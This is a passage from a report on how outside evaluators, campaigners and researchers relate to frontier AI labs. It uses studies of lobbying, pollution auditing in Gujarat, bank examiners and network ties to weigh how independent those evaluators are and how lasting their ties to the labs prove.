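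Where an organisation had no tie to a lab, the second question is whether its results lasted, rather than whether the tie did. Encode had no relationship with OpenAI that could end when a contact lost their job. SB 53 has outlasted the campaign for it, and it applies to labs regardless of who runs them. But laws depend on politics. One clause in the FRONTIER Act could have overridden much of what the campaigners had won in three states, and they may have to fight it again. Research groups and watchdogs also depend on donors, who can lose interest just as labs can.

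Outside researchers and campaigners could publish whenever they liked, which METR and Apollo cannot always do, and no lab could redact their work. The subpoenas and Southen's account bans show that using this freedom can be expensive for people with little money. It was harder for them to act on what they learned. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law but could not make it open its records, and California's attorney general has to decide whether to take the case further. From 2028, an Illinois auditor will have the right to examine a lab's compliance, although the lab will choose the auditor.

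## What studies of lobbying, auditing and networks show about ties

There are few AI cases, and the closest ties date only from 2025 and 2026. Economists and sociologists have studied similar ties in lobbying, banking and pollution control for much longer, sometimes with records on thousands of people and once with a large randomised experiment. Their findings only partly apply to AI labs, because there are just a handful of labs, their technology changes within months, and no regulator assigns anyone to inspect them.

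### What a contact is worth

Many congressional staff become lobbyists, and people have long disagreed about whether clients pay them for their contacts or for their ability and knowledge. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by examining lobbyists' revenue when a senator they used to work for leaves office. The lobbyist loses a contact in power but still knows just as much about tax law or the workings of Congress. If revenue falls, clients were probably paying partly for the contact.

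Revenue fell by 24%. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues worked this out from the reports that lobbying firms filed every six months between 1998 and 2008. They compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the senator left, and used as a benchmark lobbyists whose former employers belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed in office. In simplified form, their model was:

log(revenue) = the lobbyist's usual level + β × (number of former employers still in office) + trend for that party and chamber + effect of experience + error

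Here β is roughly the proportion by which one contact in office raises a lobbyist's revenue. Losing a senator as a contact in office cost the median lobbyist about $182,000 a year in revenue. The researchers credited each lobbyist with the full value of every contract they worked on, including contracts shared with colleagues, so this figure is not a loss of salary.

The timing supports their explanation. Revenue did not clearly decline before the senator left, fell in the following six months, and was still 20% lower three years later. The loss also depended on the senator's power. It was 36% if the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and 31% for the Appropriations Committee, while lobbyists whose senators had sat on neither committee had no measurable loss. Only 88 lobbyists in the study lost a senator, so the figures for single committees are rough.

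Ties to AI labs also depend on people with authority, and an outside organisation could lose a lot when one of them leaves. But METR kept its tie to OpenAI after its technical contact there was dismissed. METR had its own reputation and OpenAI had publicly promised to admit evaluators, neither of which depended on one employee. By contrast, a former Senate aide may offer clients little that another lobbyist can't, apart from a connection to the senator.

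### Contacts compared with knowledge

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) estimated how much clients pay for lobbyists' connections and for their expertise. They used US federal records from 1999 to 2008 that named about 37,000 lobbyists. They treated lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaigns, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues. They then compared what clients paid for about 191,000 pieces of work by lobbying firms, adjusting for subject, year and team size.

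Clients paid 8–10% more when someone on the lobbying team had a relevant connection, and 3–5% more when the team had a relevant specialist. The study also followed experienced lobbyists across different teams to estimate what each one added. By this measure, lobbyists with many connections still earned more, but specialists did not.

Lobbyists also followed their contacts from one subject to another. If a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, connected lobbyists became more likely to start lobbying on defence. When spending on an issue rose sharply, specialists in it did not earn more, because other lobbyists began working on it too. The number of lobbyists working on an issue grew by about 5% for every 10% rise in spending, and the share of specialists among them fell.

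Knowledge helped lobbyists reach politicians from the opposing party. Of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a given politician, 17% belonged to the opposing party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. This fits METR's experience with Anthropic, which gave METR much closer access after a harsh public review.

These premiums are less certain than the 24% fall in the other study. A campaign donation is a crude sign of a relationship, and successful lobbyists may both charge more and donate to more politicians. Expertise is probably scarcer in AI than in Congress. A lobbying firm can borrow an expert from a university or a client, but few people outside the labs know in detail how a lab trains its models, so expertise should count for more relative to contacts. The effect of a boom in demand may carry over better to AI. New audit laws and the labs' promises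 are creating demand for evaluators, and the lobbying results suggest that generalists will supply much of it.

Both studies measure what clients pay rather than the influence they gain, and a client can pay for a meeting that changes nothing. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the field, Bombardini and Trebbi list measuring lobbying's effect on government policy among the main unresolved methodological problems. Even with a decade of public filings, economists face the same difficulty as anyone trying to work out whether OpenAI would have changed its gpt-oss procedure without outside reviewers.

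### Gaps between groups

Suppose safety researchers at two labs rarely talk to each other, but an outsider talks to both. Ronald Burt, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, calls this gap a structural hole, and the outsider's relationships across it are bridges. *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning* quotes his 1992 definition of a hole as a "separation between nonredundant contacts". Contacts are redundant if they are closely connected to each other, because they will probably pass on the same news. Two friends on one team at Anthropic are largely redundant, but friends at Anthropic and OpenAI may not be.

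According to Burt (2012), a go-between hears a wider range of information, hears it earlier, and can take an idea from one group to another that can use it. Burt (2015) cites numerous studies in which go-betweens earned more than their peers, received better evaluations and reached senior posts sooner. Some of this may be because able people attract more varied contacts in the first place.

An evaluator's contracts rule out much of the third advantage, even if it works with several labs and so seems well placed to act as a go-between. METR can't tell OpenAI what it saw in Anthropic's training records, but it can publish its conclusions and reuse its methods, as it did when it assessed four companies for its Frontier Risk Report. Shlegeris, who hears about one lab from friends at another, may be freer to pass on what he learns, so an informal tie can be more useful than a formal one for sharing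 information between labs.

Rapid change might increase the advantage. ESMT Berlin's *Exclusive brokerage and organizational performance in market crises* describes a study of investment banks using data on US share offerings from 1985 to 2006, a period that includes the dot-com crash. ESMT Berlin's *Firms with exclusive networks excel by 7% in market crises* reports that the study's "exclusive brokers", firms whose partners had no other go-between, did about 7% better in the crisis than firms without such a position. Few organisations around the labs are in that position, since METR, Apollo, AISI and CAISI have all worked with OpenAI. A bank can also act quickly on what it hears, while an evaluator's contract may forbid doing so.

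Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, argued that being a go-between also has a disadvantage. People with varied contacts usually have weaker relationships with each of them, so less information passes through each one. A few close contacts can therefore provide more new information than many distant ones, particularly where information goes out of date quickly. The study used email from a recruitment firm, which is very different from an AI lab, but the idea fits METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which most of the team changed their minds only after weeks of close contact.

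### How quickly ties disappear

Burt's 2002 study *Bridge Decay* followed the working relationships of bankers in one large financial organisation over four years. Nine in ten bridges disappeared from one year to the next, a higher rate than for other relationships. Bankers with more experience of bridges lost them more slowly. Burt counted a relationship as gone when a banker stopped naming the other person as someone they did regular, important business with, so the two may still have been on good terms.

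At that rate, an organisation with ten contacts across different labs would have one left after a year. The real rate is probably lower for formal ties. Burt studied relationships between individuals that weren't maintained by contracts, while METR and OpenAI have had a reason to deal with each other whenever a new model is due. Burt's findings apply more closely to personal contacts, whose information about a lab also goes out of date quickly. Even if the friendship lasts, a friend who left OpenAI a year ago may know little about its current models.

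The bankers chose whom to work with, so it is hard to tell from them why some ties last. *Reorganization and Tie Decay Choices* (Kleinbaum, 2018) instead studied MBA students whose business school assigned them to class sections at random and later reshuffled them at random, so friends who had shared a classroom no longer met there. Students tended to keep friends who were valuable to them, who also regarded them as friends, or who shared other friends with them. Students with a Machiavellian (calculating and self-serving) personality were especially likely to keep the valuable contacts.

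Friendships at one business school are only loosely comparable to ties with a company, but a lab that reorganises its teams or loses staff breaks up the same kind of routine contact. The findings suggest that an outside organisation will keep more of its ties if it is useful to the lab and if several people on each side know one another. Many people in AI safety already share friends, which may help explain why the personal relationships around Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant outlasted its board seat. But people who share friends are also more likely to hear the same news, so the longest-lasting ties may bring the least new information.

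### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, much as a frontier lab generally chooses its own assessors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years.

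| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Experimental audits | Outside assessment of an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | Usually the lab |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the work | The lab, or donors in METR's case |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | 20% chance of an unannounced second measurement | No routine repeat by a second assessor |
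| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | None |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% | Unknown |

The researchers checked how often auditors misreported by having an independent agency measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the ordinary system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Some had probably not taken all the measurements. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200–300, often less than the cost of doing the work.

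The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

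Gujarat already had rules like those proposed for AI audits. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. False reporting was still widespread, though the regulator hardly enforced these rules. A law that licenses AI auditors but lets labs choose them could fail in the same way if nobody checks the auditors' work.

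METR has adopted one part of the Gujarat reform by refusing the labs' money. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and second measurements together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of changing who pays the auditor. They did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately. Refusing the labs' money also doesn't stop a lab from declining to renew METR's access, whereas a plant in the experiment couldn't dismiss its auditor.

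The small number of labs probably makes this pressure stronger. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. An evaluator that divides its time equally between four labs loses 25% if one of them ends its access. Randomly assigning evaluators to labs would be harder because so few are qualified, and no regulator yet has the power to impose it on the labs.

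Second measurements are the easiest part to copy. Another evaluator could rerun some of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint, and AISI or CAISI could do this without a new law if the lab agreed. This would work for a test with a clear score, but much less well for a judgement such as METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research. There is no legal limit to compare that estimate with, and METR's staff did not fully agree on it.

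The researchers could run the experiment only because they had a tie to the regulator. 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programmes, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the researchers kept promoting the findings inside Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### Examiners inside banks

Auditors in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment reveals little about people who work beside a company's staff for months, as METR's six evaluators are due to do at Anthropic. Bank examiners are a closer comparison, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has long placed teams of them inside the largest banks it supervises.

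After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Examiners' findings went through so many rounds of internal agreement that they lost much of their force. One employee reported seeing supervisors start to take the bank's side within three weeks on the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to do so.

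The report was an internal inquiry based on interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked from their own offices, and they may have missed just as much. The people he interviewed also already knew how the crisis had turned out. But he describes a problem that pay rules don't address, because the New York Fed, not the banks, paid the examiners. An examiner who needs a bank's staff to explain its records every day has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

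This part of the comparison seems to apply directly to embedded evaluators, who depend on employees to find and interpret internal data, but other parts don't. A bank can't expel its examiners or refuse them its records, while Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators voluntarily and decide what to show them. Bank examiners also generally have to keep their findings secret, whereas METR can publish its conclusions. If METR's reports ever become gentler, outsiders can notice and ask why. METR's small size may help too, since fewer managers have to approve a finding before publication.

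Beim's account also suggests that an evaluation organisation could, with little effort, have staff who never work at the lab review each draft, and record any finding it softened after talking to the company. METR already did something similar when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report. Moving staff between labs would also limit friendships, but the labs would worry about their secrets, and newcomers would need weeks to learn how the next company works.

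### Influence in the other direction

Much less research exists on ties to AI companies. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. They asked how the industry might cause regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies more than the public.

Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers focus on, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten described academic capture, in which companies shape research, for example by funding it, and nine described control over the information that reaches government. Seven pointed to the status of people in the industry, which can make officials more willing to accept their views. The experts worried most that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too much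 over others.

These numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel and do not measure how much influence passed through it. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before the US administration changed in 2025 and before most of the evaluation agreements of 2026. The researchers also could not establish what policy would have been without the companies, the same gap economists have found in research on lobbying.

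The interviews are still useful because they raise the possibility that when an outside organisation seeks a tie to influence a lab, the lab influences the organisation more. Free model use, research funding and early information give an outsider reasons to study the questions a lab finds convenient, even if the lab never asks for a favourable result. The Gujarat reforms would do little about this, because they changed how auditors answered a question that the law had already set, whereas the labs helped to set the questions in the voluntary agreements of 2026.
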